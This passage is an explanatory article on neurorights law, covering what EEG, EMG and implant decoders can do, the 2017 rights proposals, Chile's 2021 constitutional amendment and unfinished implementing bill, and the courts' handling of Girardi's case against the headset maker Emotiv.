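# Neurorights laws as a precedent for new legal rights in response to AI

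## What neurorights are and how law responds to new technology

Neurorights are proposed legal rights specific to the brain and mind. The best known is mental privacy, a person's control over who may learn what is in their mind. Others include mental integrity, which protects against harmful or unwanted interference with the mind, and cognitive liberty, the freedom to use or refuse technologies that act on it. Most of the proposals go back to 2017. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and several US states have since added brain data to their privacy statutes. UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the subject in November 2025.

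Neurotechnology means devices that record or alter activity of the nervous system, from hospital implants to consumer headsets. Lawmakers took an interest in it largely because artificial intelligence was making its signals easier to interpret. The resulting laws are an early trial of creating new rights in response to a new technology, an approach people now propose for deepfakes, automated persuasion and other AI capabilities. Creating a right adds a new entitlement or protected category to a constitution, treaty or statute. The alternative is to extend an existing right to the new technology through a court's interpretation or a regulator's guidance.

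### What the devices record

An electroencephalography (EEG) headset measures small fluctuations in voltage through electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of a great many neurons through bone and skin, mixed with interference from blinks and jaw muscles. The recording shows rhythms and reactions to a sound or an image, but not the firing of a single cell. Laboratory systems have 32 to 256 channels and consumer devices have 8 to 14, according to *Traditional Machine Learning Outperforms EEGNet for Consumer-Grade EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025).

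A muscle-sensing band on the wrist or forearm uses surface electromyography, in which electrodes detect the electrical activity of muscles as they contract. One early product, the Myo armband of 2013, had eight electrodes and cost about $200. *Advances in electromyography armbands for gesture recognition and multimodal fusion* (2025), a review, describes a test with five users in which software distinguished five hand movements with 88% accuracy. Muscles contract because motor nerves fire, so the signal starts in the nervous system, but it reveals a movement of the hand. Whether the band yields neural data (information obtained by measuring nervous-system activity) therefore depends on the wording of each law.

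Implants sit much closer to the neurons that produce the signals. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls speech, close enough to record individual neurons.

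All three devices produce voltages over time, and inferring something about a person from those voltages requires a decoder. To build one, engineers record the signal while someone does a known thing, such as reading a given sentence aloud or fighting off sleep. They train a machine-learning model on these examples until it can predict what the person was doing from the signal alone, then run it on new recordings. In Card and colleagues' system, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound the man is trying to make, and a language model picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

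A decoder can only output answers its designers provided for. A drowsiness detector returns "drowsy" or "alert" whatever the wearer is thinking. Language models also make the output more fluent than the signal warrants. *Myovox* (2026), a paper on reading speech from facial muscles, cites a system that decodes typing from brain scans, in which a language model increased the number of correct words but raised the share of wrong characters from 28% to 31%.

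### What decoders can and cannot do

Implants now work well enough for daily life. The man in Card and colleagues' study used his at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researcher present. He communicated at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. When the researchers asked him to say sentences shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of the words right.

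He was trying to speak and wanted the machine to understand him. Inner speech, which people keep to themselves, is the harder case for privacy. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied it in four people with implants. When two of them silently imagined given sentences, the decoder got between 26% and 54% of the words wrong on a 125,000-word vocabulary. The team also looked for inner speech they had not asked for. They had two participants count coloured shapes in a grid, without telling them how, and a decoder restricted to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on. But when they prompted people to think about things like a favourite film quotation, most of the output was gibberish. The researchers also showed that a decoder of attempted speech can be trained to ignore inner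 speech, and they built a lock that opens only when the user silently says a keyword.

Decoding from outside the skull is much less accurate. Researchers at Meta and two French institutions had healthy volunteers type memorised sentences and trained a model, Brain2Qwerty, to reconstruct the text from their brain activity. With magnetoencephalography (MEG), which requires a large stationary scanner, the model got 29% of characters wrong on average (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*). With EEG, the technique in consumer headsets, it got 65% wrong, according to a report in China's Science and Technology Daily (张, 2026, *脑机接口技术借AI实现脑活动转文字*). Even for the best EEG participant, it got 61% wrong, according to the study's preprint, *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025).

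Consumer headsets have fewer electrodes than laboratory caps, and people move around while wearing them. They are better at detecting coarse mental states, such as drowsiness, than at decoding words. *Smart Wearable EEG Devices* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which electrodes worn in the ear detected drowsiness in nine people with about 93% accuracy, but notes that many studies in the field are small and limited to one task. *Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems* (2026), a systematic review, found no study that had run the same method on both laboratory equipment and a consumer headset, so it is unknown how much accuracy a decoder loses between the two.

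The recordings can still be harmful even if decoding is weak, because a company can keep them until better decoders arrive. Spichak (2025) reported in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* that the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group, surveyed 30 user agreements from companies selling neurotechnology directly to consumers. Of these, 29 would let the company sell the data to others.

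Neural data also differ from inferred mental data, the conclusions about a person's mood, attention, intentions or health that software draws from neural or other data. For example, *Fear-EEG-AI* (2026) points out that an EEG shows brain activity that may be compatible with fear, not fear itself. A program that labels the wearer "afraid" has made an inference, which can be wrong. Software can also infer mental states without a brain sensor. Radu's *Cognitive frontiers* (2025) lists eye-tracking, voice analysis and facial emotion recognition among the commercial tools that already do so. A law that protects only neural recordings does not cover these tools. Nita Farahany, a legal scholar at Duke University, told Spichak that any biometric data deserve more protection when they are used to infer mental states.

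### The proposals of 2017

The idea of a right to govern one's own mind is older than most of these devices. *On Neurorights* (Ienca, 2021) traces it to writings on cognitive liberty in the early 2000s, which treated it as a fundamental right. In 2017, two groups of authors proposed lists of rights based on it.

Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, proposed four rights, including cognitive liberty and mental privacy. They adopted a narrow form of cognitive liberty, the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. Mental privacy protects brain information from illegitimate access, including signals that people give off without knowing it. They thought ordinary privacy law was insufficient because it protects information that people record and share, whereas a brain recording is hard to separate from the neural activity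 that produced it. They did not want mental privacy to be absolute, and saw good initial reasons for letting courts order brain scans of suspects in serious crimes, much as they order DNA tests. They left open whether this would force suspects to incriminate themselves.

Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights already protected mental integrity. Ienca and Andorno read the provision as concerned with mental health and wanted to widen it. An intervention would threaten the widened right only if it directly accessed and manipulated neural signals, lacked the person's informed consent, and caused physical or psychological harm. Hijacking a brain-controlled wheelchair through its user's signals could meet all three conditions. A manipulative advertisement, however harmful, would fail the first because it doesn't directly access neural signals. Their fourth right, psychological continuity,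 protects personal identity and the coherence of a person's mental life from technological interference, according to *Neurorights*, a 2026 article on law reform in the global South.

This list includes both new rights and extensions of existing ones, and Ienca and Andorno had a precedent for that in genetics. The Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights of 1997 recognised an entirely new right, the right not to know one's own genetic information, while lawyers adapted the existing rights to privacy and non-discrimination to genetic data. Ienca and Andorno also expected the objection of rights inflation, the worry that adding many new rights weakens them all. They answered it with criteria from the international lawyer Philip Alston. A new human right should reflect a fundamental social value, fit existing human rights law without repeating it, be able to win very wide international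 agreement, and be precise enough to give rise to identifiable rights and obligations. They judged that their four proposed rights met these criteria.

Neuroscientists and engineers made the other proposal. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, belonged to the Morningside Group, which met there in May 2017 and included people from Google and the neurotechnology start-up Kernel. In *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, Yuste and Goering (2017) and 23 co-authors named four areas of concern: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. They wanted neural data to stay private unless a person opts in to sharing it, and suggested regulating its sale with rules like the laws against selling organs. They asked states to add "neurorights" clauses, covering identity and agency, to international treaties. Since even the Universal Declaration of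 Human Rights is not legally binding, they also wanted a convention defining prohibited acts.

The group's work led two years later to the NeuroRights Initiative at Columbia and then to the Neurorights Foundation, which absorbed it. Agency and identity became separate entries, so the four concerns turned into five rights:

1. Mental privacy: people can keep data about their mental activity from unwanted disclosure.
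2. Personal identity: people control their mental integrity and sense of self.
3. Free will: people have freedom of thought and choose their own actions.
4. Fair access to mental augmentation: national and international guidelines ensure a just distribution of neurotechnology's benefits.
5. Protection from algorithmic bias: people have protection from biases that technologies insert or amplify.

The fifth right, protection against bias, concerns AI in general and not the brain. Yuste and Goering's evidence for it came from Google's advertising system, which showed women postings for lower-paid jobs, and from software used by US law-enforcement agencies, which wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar records. In *Novel Neurorights*, Bublitz (2022), a criminal lawyer at Hamburg, quotes an earlier wording of the right that called for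 countermeasures against bias throughout machine learning, and objects that such a right has no special relation to neurons. Ienca and Andorno's list contains neither this right nor fair access to augmentation, as Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini (2023) observe in *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation*. Yuste and Goering wrote that their concerns "also apply to AI". Their section on privacy begins with a study in which typing patterns helped to diagnose Parkinson's disease earlier, without a brain sensor.

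The Neurorights Foundation's position on creating new rights is less settled than its list suggests. Spichak reported that in 2022 the Foundation reviewed seven human rights treaties and concluded that protecting brain data would require amendments or new rights. It now states that neurorights "are not new human rights" but rest on existing treaties or can develop through further interpretation of them. It still works to amend national laws, and Yuste helped draft Chile's constitutional text.

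### How law can respond

Lawmakers, courts and international bodies can respond to a new technology in several ways, which differ in who must obey and who can act on a breach.

A constitution primarily binds the state. Legislatures may not pass ordinary laws that contradict it, and in many countries judges can set aside laws that do. Some legal systems also let people invoke constitutional rights in court against companies. Chile amended its constitution to say that the law "shall especially protect brain activity" and the information coming from it. Constitutional provisions like this are slow to pass and hard to undo. Bublitz stresses that constitutional and human rights are meant to work this way, and that they need special justification because they restrict what a democratic majority can decide.

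More modestly, a statute can add a category to an existing scheme. Many privacy laws set stricter rules for sensitive data, such as health information, usually by requiring consent or giving people a right to limit its use. Colorado did not have to design a new system of duties when it amended its privacy act in 2024 to cover data about a person's neural properties. Such a statute binds the companies or agencies that fall under its definitions. A regulator or attorney general normally enforces it, and individuals can sue only where the legislature has given them a private right of action.

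Courts can apply existing rights to new technologies without any new legal text, because drafters word fundamental rights broadly enough to cover cases nobody foresaw. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, does not explicitly mention self-incrimination, yet the European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly held that the right to a fair trial implies protection against it. A judgment binds the parties, and how far it binds later courts varies between legal systems. Someone has to bring the case first, which takes money and patience. The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre told Spichak that she did not understand calls for new rights from people who had not tested the existing ones in court, though she also said that suing a technology company is very hard. A regulator can extend a right more cheaply by publishing guidance on how it will apply existing law. The guidance has less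 force than a judgment, but a company that ignores it risks an investigation.

International bodies mostly work through soft law, meaning recommendations and declarations that states adopt without a legal duty to follow them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first such text on neurotechnology in 2019, a recommendation on responsible innovation to which 39 countries adhere. Radu lists further texts from the Organization of American States, European ministers and UNESCO, and notes that no binding international framework on neurotechnology exists. Nobody can sue on a recommendation alone, but it has legal effect when a government copies it into national law or a judge relies on it to interpret a binding right.

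### Questions to put to each law

A single dispute can involve several of these routes at once, so a court's mention of a new right is poor evidence that the right affected the outcome. Four questions help determine whether it did.

Neurorights differ in what new demands they let a person make, and of whom. A right to have a headset maker delete one's recordings lets a person make a demand of an identifiable company. A clause that directs the legislature to regulate gives people much less until the legislature acts. Fair access to augmentation, the fourth right on the Foundation's list, calls for guidelines, and it is unclear whom a person without access would hold responsible.

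Alegre argues that the European Union already has laws against exploiting people's data and that the problem is enforcement. If so, a new right enforced by the same authorities would change little, but one that individuals could enforce in court might change a good deal.

Bublitz argues that every right has drawbacks. Strict rules on neural data may obstruct beneficial research, and strong mental privacy may keep evidence from criminal courts. A new right can also weaken existing ones. Alegre argues that people who ask for a new right concede that existing rights do not cover the problem, which gives companies "a kind of a free pass" until the new right is adopted.

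One way to test the effect of a neurorights law is to ask whether a case would come out differently without it. Bublitz put nearly this question to the advocates of neurorights when he wrote that it was not easy to see which legal case their proposals would decide differently. Where a court has ruled, one can remove the new law from the judges' reasons and check whether privacy, data protection or consumer law would still support the same order against the same party. Where nobody has sued, one can only compare the duties that the new and older laws impose on paper. The test misses the possibility that a new right may prompt somebody to sue, or a company to change its terms, in a matter that older law could have settled years before. Evidence of that effect has to come from what claimants and companies did after the law passed.

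## Chile's constitutional amendment and its unfinished implementing law

Article 19 of Chile's 1980 Constitution is a numbered list of rights. Number 1 guarantees life and physical and psychic (mental) integrity. Number 4 guarantees private life and, since 2018, the protection of personal data. In 2021 Congress added a paragraph about technology and the brain to number 1, making Chile the first country with such a provision in its constitution. The paragraph leaves the details to an ordinary statute. Senators introduced a bill for that statute in 2020, but Congress has not yet passed it.

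### From a lecture to a motion

In January 2019 Yuste spoke at the Congreso Futuro, an annual public event on future technologies that a committee of the Chilean Senate coordinates. According to Ruiz, Valera and colleagues (2024), in *Neurorights in the Constitution*, he warned the politicians in charge of the event that machines could now read emotions, thoughts and even the unconscious straight from the brain. That claim overstated what decoders could do, and it still does. Senator Guido Girardi took up the cause. According to Reche Tello (2021), in *Nuevos derechos frente a la neurotecnología*, Girardi announced on 28 May that he was working with Columbia's NeuroRights Initiative, and a first proposal for constitutional reform followed on 2 October 2019.

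Sixteen days later, protests against inequality broke out in Santiago, with looting and arson. A week after that, more than 1.2 million people marched peacefully, and in November Congress agreed to hold a referendum on a new constitution. Ruiz and colleagues suggest this mood may have made neurorights more attractive, because some legislators wanted a constitution that would contain every possible right. Girardi already had a proposal before the protests, so they weren't the source of the idea, but they may help explain why it met so little resistance.

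On 7 October 2020 Girardi and four other senators, from parties of the left and the right, filed a motion to amend the Constitution and a companion bill to implement the amendment. Eighteen days later Chileans voted to write a new Constitution, so the text the senators were amending looked likely to be replaced. But voters rejected the proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023, and the old Constitution, including the amendment, is still in force.

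*Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, 2024), the official legislative history, records the senators' reasons. They pointed to Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, which had just shown a wireless device recording from a pig's brain. They also argued that human rights had grown in response to technology before. Their examples included the right to privacy, which two American lawyers set out in an 1890 article, and "informational self-determination", a person's power over information about them, which Germany's Constitutional Court recognised in a 1983 case about the census. These are odd precedents for an amendment, since the German court derived the right from existing guarantees of dignity and personality, without new constitutional text.

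At the time, amending this chapter of the Constitution required the votes of two thirds of all sitting deputies and senators. Each chamber votes first on the idea of a bill ("in general") and then on its wording. *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026) reports that the Senate approved the idea by 37 votes to none and the wording by 39 to none, and that the Chamber of Deputies approved the reform in general with 143 votes in favour, none against and one abstention. Marca Chile's *Chile passes law to protect neuro rights or brain rights* reports 121 votes in favour and five abstentions in the Chamber vote that completed the reform's passage on 29 September 2021. The two Chamber figures may belong to different votes, and both are well above the 104 required. The official gazette published the amendment as Law 21.383 on 25 October 2021.

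Belisario and colleagues find the near-unanimity worrying and take it as a sign that Congress never seriously debated the reform, but there was at least some debate. The Senate committee heard the science minister, university rectors, philosophers and Yuste, and one of Ruiz's co-authors, Paulina Ramos, attended its sessions. In *¿Cómo avanzar en los nuevos Neuroderechos y en su regulación?* (2021), eleven legal academics, including Barcia Lehmann and Bedecarratz Scholz, published comments on both the amendment and the bill. The amendment's wording changed almost completely before Congress adopted it.

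### What Congress adopted

The senators first proposed an article that prohibited any authority or individual from increasing, diminishing or disturbing people's physical and psychic integrity "through any technological mechanism" without due consent. The article opened by linking that integrity to people's enjoyment of their identity and freedom. It ended by allowing only a statute to limit "this right" and to set the requirements for valid consent.

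The first of the adopted paragraph's two sentences provides that scientific and technological development "shall be at the service of people" (*estará al servicio de las personas*). This covers all of science and technology, including AI systems unrelated to brain recordings, but it does not specify who owes what duty to whom.

Development must also respect life and "physical and psychic integrity" (*integridad física y psíquica*), which number 1 already protected. The English version in Ruiz and colleagues' article leaves out "psychic", so a reader relying on it would think the sentence protected only the body.

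The amendment's second sentence provides that "the law shall regulate" (*la ley regulará*) the requirements, conditions and restrictions for using science and technology on people. "The law" here means a statute passed by Congress. The senators wanted a statute because they thought rules on neurotechnology should come from public debate and not only from ethical codes that scientists write for themselves.

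Chile's amendment requires the law to "especially" protect brain activity (*la actividad cerebral*), but does not specify what this protection consists of or how it should differ from the protection of, say, medical records.

The paragraph ends with "the information coming from it" (*la información proveniente de ella*). As Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out, the phrase covers more than the raw electrical signal. It leaves open how far protection extends once software has turned that signal into a score or a profile. English accounts often translate *proveniente de* as "derived from", which suggests processing, but the Spanish is plainer. Taken literally, it would also cover a person's speech and typing, since these come from brain activity too. Judges and legislators will have to find a narrower meaning with little guidance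 from the text.

None of the five rights on the Neurorights Foundation's list appears in the constitutional paragraph, though press reports gave the opposite impression. The Star's agency report *In the face of neurotechnology advances, Chile passes ‘neuro rights’ law* (2021) reported that lawmakers had established rights to personal identity, free will and mental privacy. The Neurorights Foundation's timeline describes the vote in the same terms.

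The motion by Girardi and his fellow senators listed five new human rights in its reasons, then described a single "right to neuroprotection" with four elements: privacy of brain information, personal identity, equality in cognitive enhancement, and control of algorithmic bias. Its proposed article named none of these. Belisario and colleagues write that the senators set out to put all five rights into the Constitution, and that Congress settled for less because "mind" and "thought" proved so hard to define, but the motion was less ambitious than that. Congress did remove a ban on interfering with a person without consent, which would have bound individuals as well as the state. For someone with a complaint against a company, losing that ban mattered more than not having the five rights named.

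### A right, a duty or a principle

The amendment's first sentence states a principle, and the second gives Congress an instruction. Neither gives a headset user something specific to demand from the manufacturer. Belisario and colleagues conclude that the amendment contains a general principle and no new human right. Reche Tello, writing while the reform was still going through Congress, similarly concluded that it gave existing rights specific protection against neurotechnology.

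The new paragraph gets more force from its place in the Constitution than from its wording. Article 20 lets people go straight to a court of appeal, through an action for protection (*acción de protección*), when an arbitrary or unlawful act threatens certain constitutional rights, including those in number 1, which contains the new text. The senators gave access to this action as a reason for putting the text there. Ciro Colombara, a lawyer who advised the committee, saw good reasons to link neuroprotection to privacy, since a company or government might read a person's mind without consent. But he thought psychic integrity covered more, because experiments suggested that devices might one day rewrite what is in the brain as well as read it.

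A claimant can therefore rely on the older right to psychic integrity and ask judges to interpret it in light of the new paragraph. Girardi did so himself, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a US headset company, to delete his brain recordings.

The duty on Congress is harder to enforce because the amendment sets no deadline. The senators had described neuroprotection as an open-ended right that legislators would define in a statute and judges would refine in individual cases. So far, judges have applied the right before legislators have defined it. The duty still limits later legislatures, because opponents could challenge a statute that stripped brain recordings of special protection as unconstitutional more easily than they could have before 2021.

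### Whether the amendment was redundant

Ruiz and colleagues, who took part in the preparatory meetings with politicians, report that even before the motion, participants questioned the point of protecting neural data when the Constitution already protected privacy. Belisario and colleagues argue in full that neurorights are redundant. Before 2021, article 19 already covered psychic integrity, private life and personal data. Law 20.120 of 2006 required biomedical research to respect fundamental rights, and Law 20.584 of 2012 required informed consent in health care. Law 19.628 of 1999 gave people rights to see, correct and delete sensitive data about them, including data on their physical and moral characteristics, private life and beliefs. In their view, a device that reads thoughts threatens the existing right to privacy but doesn't create a new one, just as a new weapon doesn't change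 the content of the right to life.

They also think the addition could do harm. Following López Silva and Madrid (2022), they warn that two overlapping provisions could confuse the people who have to interpret them. They object to singling out the brain as well, because rights belong to the whole person. Ruiz and colleagues share this concern and add that emails, search queries and location records reveal far more about people than EEG does, so a law that gives brain data special status may protect the less revealing information more strictly.

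The senators had anticipated part of the redundancy argument. They acknowledged the 2018 data guarantee but said that neural data were not "mere" personal data, so the new right would reinforce the old one. Stanford Law School's article, which takes the redundancy argument seriously, similarly argues that even if ordinary privacy law could have secured the deletion of Girardi's data, only the amendment gives information from brain activity a constitutional status of its own.

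This is true, but a separate status does little for a claimant unless it changes the result of a case, and neither the senators nor the Stanford article gives an example where it would. Colombara's point about rewriting the brain doesn't provide one either, because a device that altered someone's mind without consent would already have violated the psychic integrity that number 1 protected before 2021. The critics therefore have the better argument about the legal basis for a claim.

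The recommendation to rely on existing rights is less convincing, because those rights lacked an effective enforcer. Law 21.719 creates Chile's first data protection agency and was due to take effect in December 2026. According to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), the Senate's constitution committee gave unanimous general approval in October to a bill that would delay the law until December 2027, to give companies, public bodies and the agency more time. The amendment did not provide an enforcer either, because it directed Congress to write rules without specifying who would apply them.

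There is also little sign that the principle in the amendment's first sentence, that technology must serve people and respect their psychic integrity, has guided public policy. In September 2026 the child psychiatrist Elías Arab complained that Chile's science and technology policy still had no explicit principle of neuroprotection. In *Neuroprotección*, Arab (2026) proposed a compulsory assessment of any digital technology that the state provides to children. This is only one person's opinion, and he was thinking more of social media than of headsets, but the constitutional principle is easily broad enough to cover his concern.

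### The implementing bill

The bill to implement the amendment is Boletín 13.828-19 (a *boletín* is the file number that Congress gives a bill). According to Ruiz and colleagues, the version that the Senate approved treats medical, research and commercial uses of neurotechnology differently.

Anyone offering a neurotechnology in Chile would first have to register it with the Institute of Public Health, the agency that registers medicines and medical devices, and declare every intended use. The Institute could restrict or prohibit a use on any of four grounds:

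1. Its aim is to influence people's conduct without their consent.
2. It exploits the weaknesses of particular groups.
3. It extracts data without the user's explicit consent.
4. It harms the neuroplasticity (the brain's capacity to change) of certain groups, especially children and young adults.

Registration would close a gap in the present rules. In 2024 the Institute concluded that Emotiv's headset was not a medical device, because the company does not sell it for diagnosis or treatment, and that it fell outside the agency's ordinary powers. The bill would apply whether or not a device had a medical purpose. Some of the grounds would be hard to apply, though. All learning changes the brain, so under the fourth ground the Institute would need to distinguish harm from ordinary change, probably before anyone had studied the device's long-term use.

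The bill would leave consent to treatment and research under existing health law. For commercial uses, it would require free, informed and written consent, given in advance and specific to the application. A general user agreement that customers accept when they set up a headset could hardly meet that standard.

Liability follows the same division. In treatment and research, the general rules would continue to apply. In commercial use, the producer, importer and administrator of the technology would be strictly and jointly liable for any damage to a consumer. The victim would not have to prove negligence and could claim the full amount from any one of the three. If the manufacturer were abroad, for example, a Chilean consumer could sue a local importer instead. These rules would be less useful to someone whose recordings a company had sold, because they would still have to show that the sale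 caused them damage.

Unlike the amendment's wording, these provisions would change the outcome of actual disputes. A company would need approval for its product's uses before selling it, and a consumer injured by a device would have an easier claim than under the general rules. The provisions would also have greater drawbacks. Belisario and colleagues object that the bill defines neurotechnology so broadly that it could cover electroconvulsive therapy, deep brain stimulation and the monitoring of brain function during surgery. Some patients with severe psychiatric or neurological illness have no other treatments left.

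### The warning from earlier protective laws

Ruiz and colleagues fear that the bill would stop research that patients need, because of what happened after Law 20.584, the patients' rights law of 2012. Article 28 bars from scientific studies anyone with a psychological or intellectual disability who cannot express their wishes. Congress wanted to protect these patients from abuse, but critics warned at the time that the law would exclude them from research on their own illnesses. According to Ruiz and colleagues, the number of registered trials on conditions such as depression, schizophrenia, Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease dropped sharply as soon as the law took effect, and basic and epidemiological studies also declined.

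Congress then passed Law 20.850 of 2015, which made the holder of a trial's authorisation liable for any harm that occurred during the trial, even if the trial had not caused it. The law also shifted the burden of proof to the researchers, who had to show that they were not responsible. Ruiz and colleagues report a second dramatic fall in research, this time outside neuropsychiatry. In 2021, amendments to Law 20.584 excluded from research patients who were only temporarily unable to express their wishes. Ethics committees later relied on these laws to block researchers from collecting blood samples and clinical data from people with hantavirus, a lung infection that comes on too suddenly for anyone to ask for consent in advance. An appeal overturned that decision.

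The evidence for the two falls is incomplete. Ruiz and colleagues write that the drop in registered studies can be quantified, but their article contains no count and no comparison with other countries. Several large drug companies were cutting back psychiatric research around 2012, so some of the first fall might have happened without the law. The researchers also work on brain–computer interfaces and neurofeedback (training in which people learn to regulate their own brain signals), so they have expertise in the field and a stake in how Chile regulates it. The hantavirus case is more persuasive than the trend because it shows how the damage happens. An ethics committee risks breaking the law if it wrongly approves a study, but not if it wrongly refuses one.

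The bill's effect on this problem depends on its consent rules, about which its critics disagree. Belisario and colleagues, citing earlier work by Ruiz, argue that it would prohibit brain–computer interfaces for patients who cannot consent and hinder emergency care after a stroke. But Ruiz and colleagues describe the Senate's version as requiring strict written consent only for commercial uses, leaving treatment and research under the ordinary rules, including Law 20.584. If so, the exclusion of patients who can't consent comes mostly from existing law, and Congress could do more for them by amending article 28 than by dropping the bill.

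Two of Ruiz and colleagues' examples are also less difficult than they suggest. A patient whose brain is monitored during surgery can usually consent before the anaesthetic. Ruiz and colleagues also ask whether Chile will become the first country to prevent people with advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis from communicating through an implant, but most people with the disease could agree to one while they can still communicate. The hard case is a person who has already lost all means of expression, for whom an implant might be the only way to find out what they want. Ethics committees that read Law 20.584 strictly might well turn that person away.

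### Where the bill stands

The bill has passed the Senate and is now before the Chamber of Deputies. In an article accepted in July 2025 and published in 2026, Belisario and colleagues thought it unlikely to be revived, because the president had not renewed its "urgency", a designation that requires Congress to deal with a bill within a fixed time. But according to Stanford Law School's article, the Chamber's science and technology committee heard presentations on the bill in the week of 6 April 2026 and scheduled a session with experts, including Yuste, for the following week.

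Those hearings are the latest reported step. In July 2026 the Chamber gave general approval, with 128 votes in favour, to a separate bill against deepfakes that recognises a "right to digital integrity", according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). The Chamber has not held a comparable vote on the neurotechnology bill, which is now six years old. Until that bill becomes law, companies can sell headsets for non-medical use in Chile without registering them with the Institute of Public Health, and users who object to what a company does with the recordings have to go to court under the Constitution or rely on general data protection law.

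## The Chilean Supreme Court's Emotiv judgment

Guido Girardi, the senator who led the campaign for Chile's amendment, was also the first to invoke it in court. On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour against Emotiv, the San Francisco headset company, and ordered it to delete his brain recordings. The Neurorights Foundation calls the ruling "monumental" and presents it as an application of the amendment, although a lower court had ordered the same deletion eleven weeks earlier while dismissing Girardi's case and finding no breach of his rights.

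### The headset and the claim

Emotiv's Insight is a wireless headband with EEG sensors. The company sells it for research and "self-quantification" (tracking data about oneself), not as a medical device. Its software turns the signal into performance scores, detects facial expressions and lets the wearer give "mental commands", according to Stanford Law School.

Girardi received his headset on 21 March 2022. Context's *Hands off my brainwaves* (2023) reported that he had bought it to test the new constitutional provision. He sued in April, according to *Historic data protection ruling*, a note by the law firm OlarteMoure. The Supreme Court of Chile's (2023) judgment, Rol 105.065-2023, recounts that in between he opened an account in Emotiv's cloud and installed a program called Emotiv Launcher, accepting the company's terms both times. He chose the free licence over the paid PRO licence.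 The free licence let him record his brain activity but not export the recordings, which went to the company's cloud, so only Emotiv had a copy of his brain data. He also complained that the company kept brain information for scientific and historical research even after users closed their accounts.

Guido Girardi brought an action for protection against Emotiv under article 20 of the Constitution. He argued that the company did not adequately protect the privacy of its users' brain data, which exposed him to hacking, re-identification, resale and surveillance. He relied on his constitutional rights to psychic integrity, private life, freedom of conscience and property (article 19, numbers 1, 4, 6 and 24). He also cited the duty of due diligence and the right to have data deleted or blocked in the 1999 data protection statute, Law 19.628. He wanted Emotiv to rewrite its privacy policy for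 Chilean users, stop selling its Insight headset in Chile until it had done so, and delete his data at once.

Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented to the processing of his brain data, and that the risks he listed were hypothetical and common to any online platform. It said he could have withdrawn his consent or asked for his data to be deleted at any time, but had done neither and had not answered its emails. It also said it used only anonymised and encrypted data for research, and stored them apart from users' personal data. Law 19.628 classes data that cannot be linked to an identifiable person as "statistical data", which Emotiv argued the statute did not cover.

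Belisario and colleagues describe the lawsuit as a *mise en scène* meant to legitimize the implementing bill. They add that Girardi, a doctor and former president of the Senate, was hardly a vulnerable consumer and had voluntarily exposed himself to the risks he complained of. Test cases are common in constitutional law, and a claimant's motives don't weaken a claim. But because Girardi never asked Emotiv to delete anything, neither court had to decide what Chilean law requires when a company refuses a deletion request.

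### The Court of Appeals: a contract and a hypothetical harm

The Santiago Court of Appeals dismissed the action on 24 May 2023. *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre “neuroderechos”* (Pino Pino, 2025) describes the court's reasoning. The court first applied the Civil Code, under which a contract binds those who agree to it, to Girardi's purchase of the product. It then turned to the data protection statute, Law 19.628, which allows a company to process personal data if the person expressly consents, and reasoned that Girardi had consented at every stage.

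The court saw informational self-determination as the constitutional right at stake. The senators had cited this idea from German case law in their motion, but the court took it from Chile's Constitutional Tribunal, which had already connected it with private life and personal data. The court also held that Law 19.628 binds private companies and applies in cyberspace, so Emotiv's cloud fell under Chilean law.

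The claim then failed for lack of harm. A claimant in an action for protection must show that an act has taken away, disturbed or threatened their own right, and a threat must be present, precise and serious. The court considered the risks Girardi described abstract, and the action does not let one person sue on behalf of users in general. The court also found no evidence that Emotiv had been careless with his data or had refused to delete them. It nevertheless ordered the company to delete them within 15 days, because the company had said it was willing to do so.

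The weakest part of this ruling is its reliance on consent. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino (2024), in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, point out that Emotiv's terms were a contract of adhesion, which a customer can only accept or refuse as a whole. A customer who refused could not make full use of a headset they had already bought. Requiring a present threat also suits brain recordings poorly, because a company can keep them until better decoders exist, and by then a court can do little.

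### The Supreme Court's reasoning

The Supreme Court's Third Chamber unanimously reversed the ruling. Its judges kept the lower court's account of the facts, removed the other nineteen paragraphs and wrote ten of their own.

The court first quoted the constitutional amendment in full, along with passages from the senators' motion about the unpredictable effects of technology, and called the new text "a direct mandate of protection" (*un mandato directo de protección*). It then cited three international texts. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a binding treaty, gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, which if anything favours access to new devices. The other two are non-binding UNESCO declarations, on science and on bioethics, which call for research to respect human rights, privacy and personal integrity. None of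 the three has rules on selling consumer products.

The judges then turned to Law 20.120 of 2006, on scientific research on human beings. Article 11 requires prior, express, free and informed consent from anyone who takes part in research. Participants must know the purpose, benefits and risks, sign a record of their consent, and consent again if the terms change in more than minor ways. Emotiv had argued that anonymised data were statistics it could use freely. The judges answered that the company first needed people's specific consent to the research, with its purpose stated, and that customers do not give such consent by accepting the terms of a purchase.

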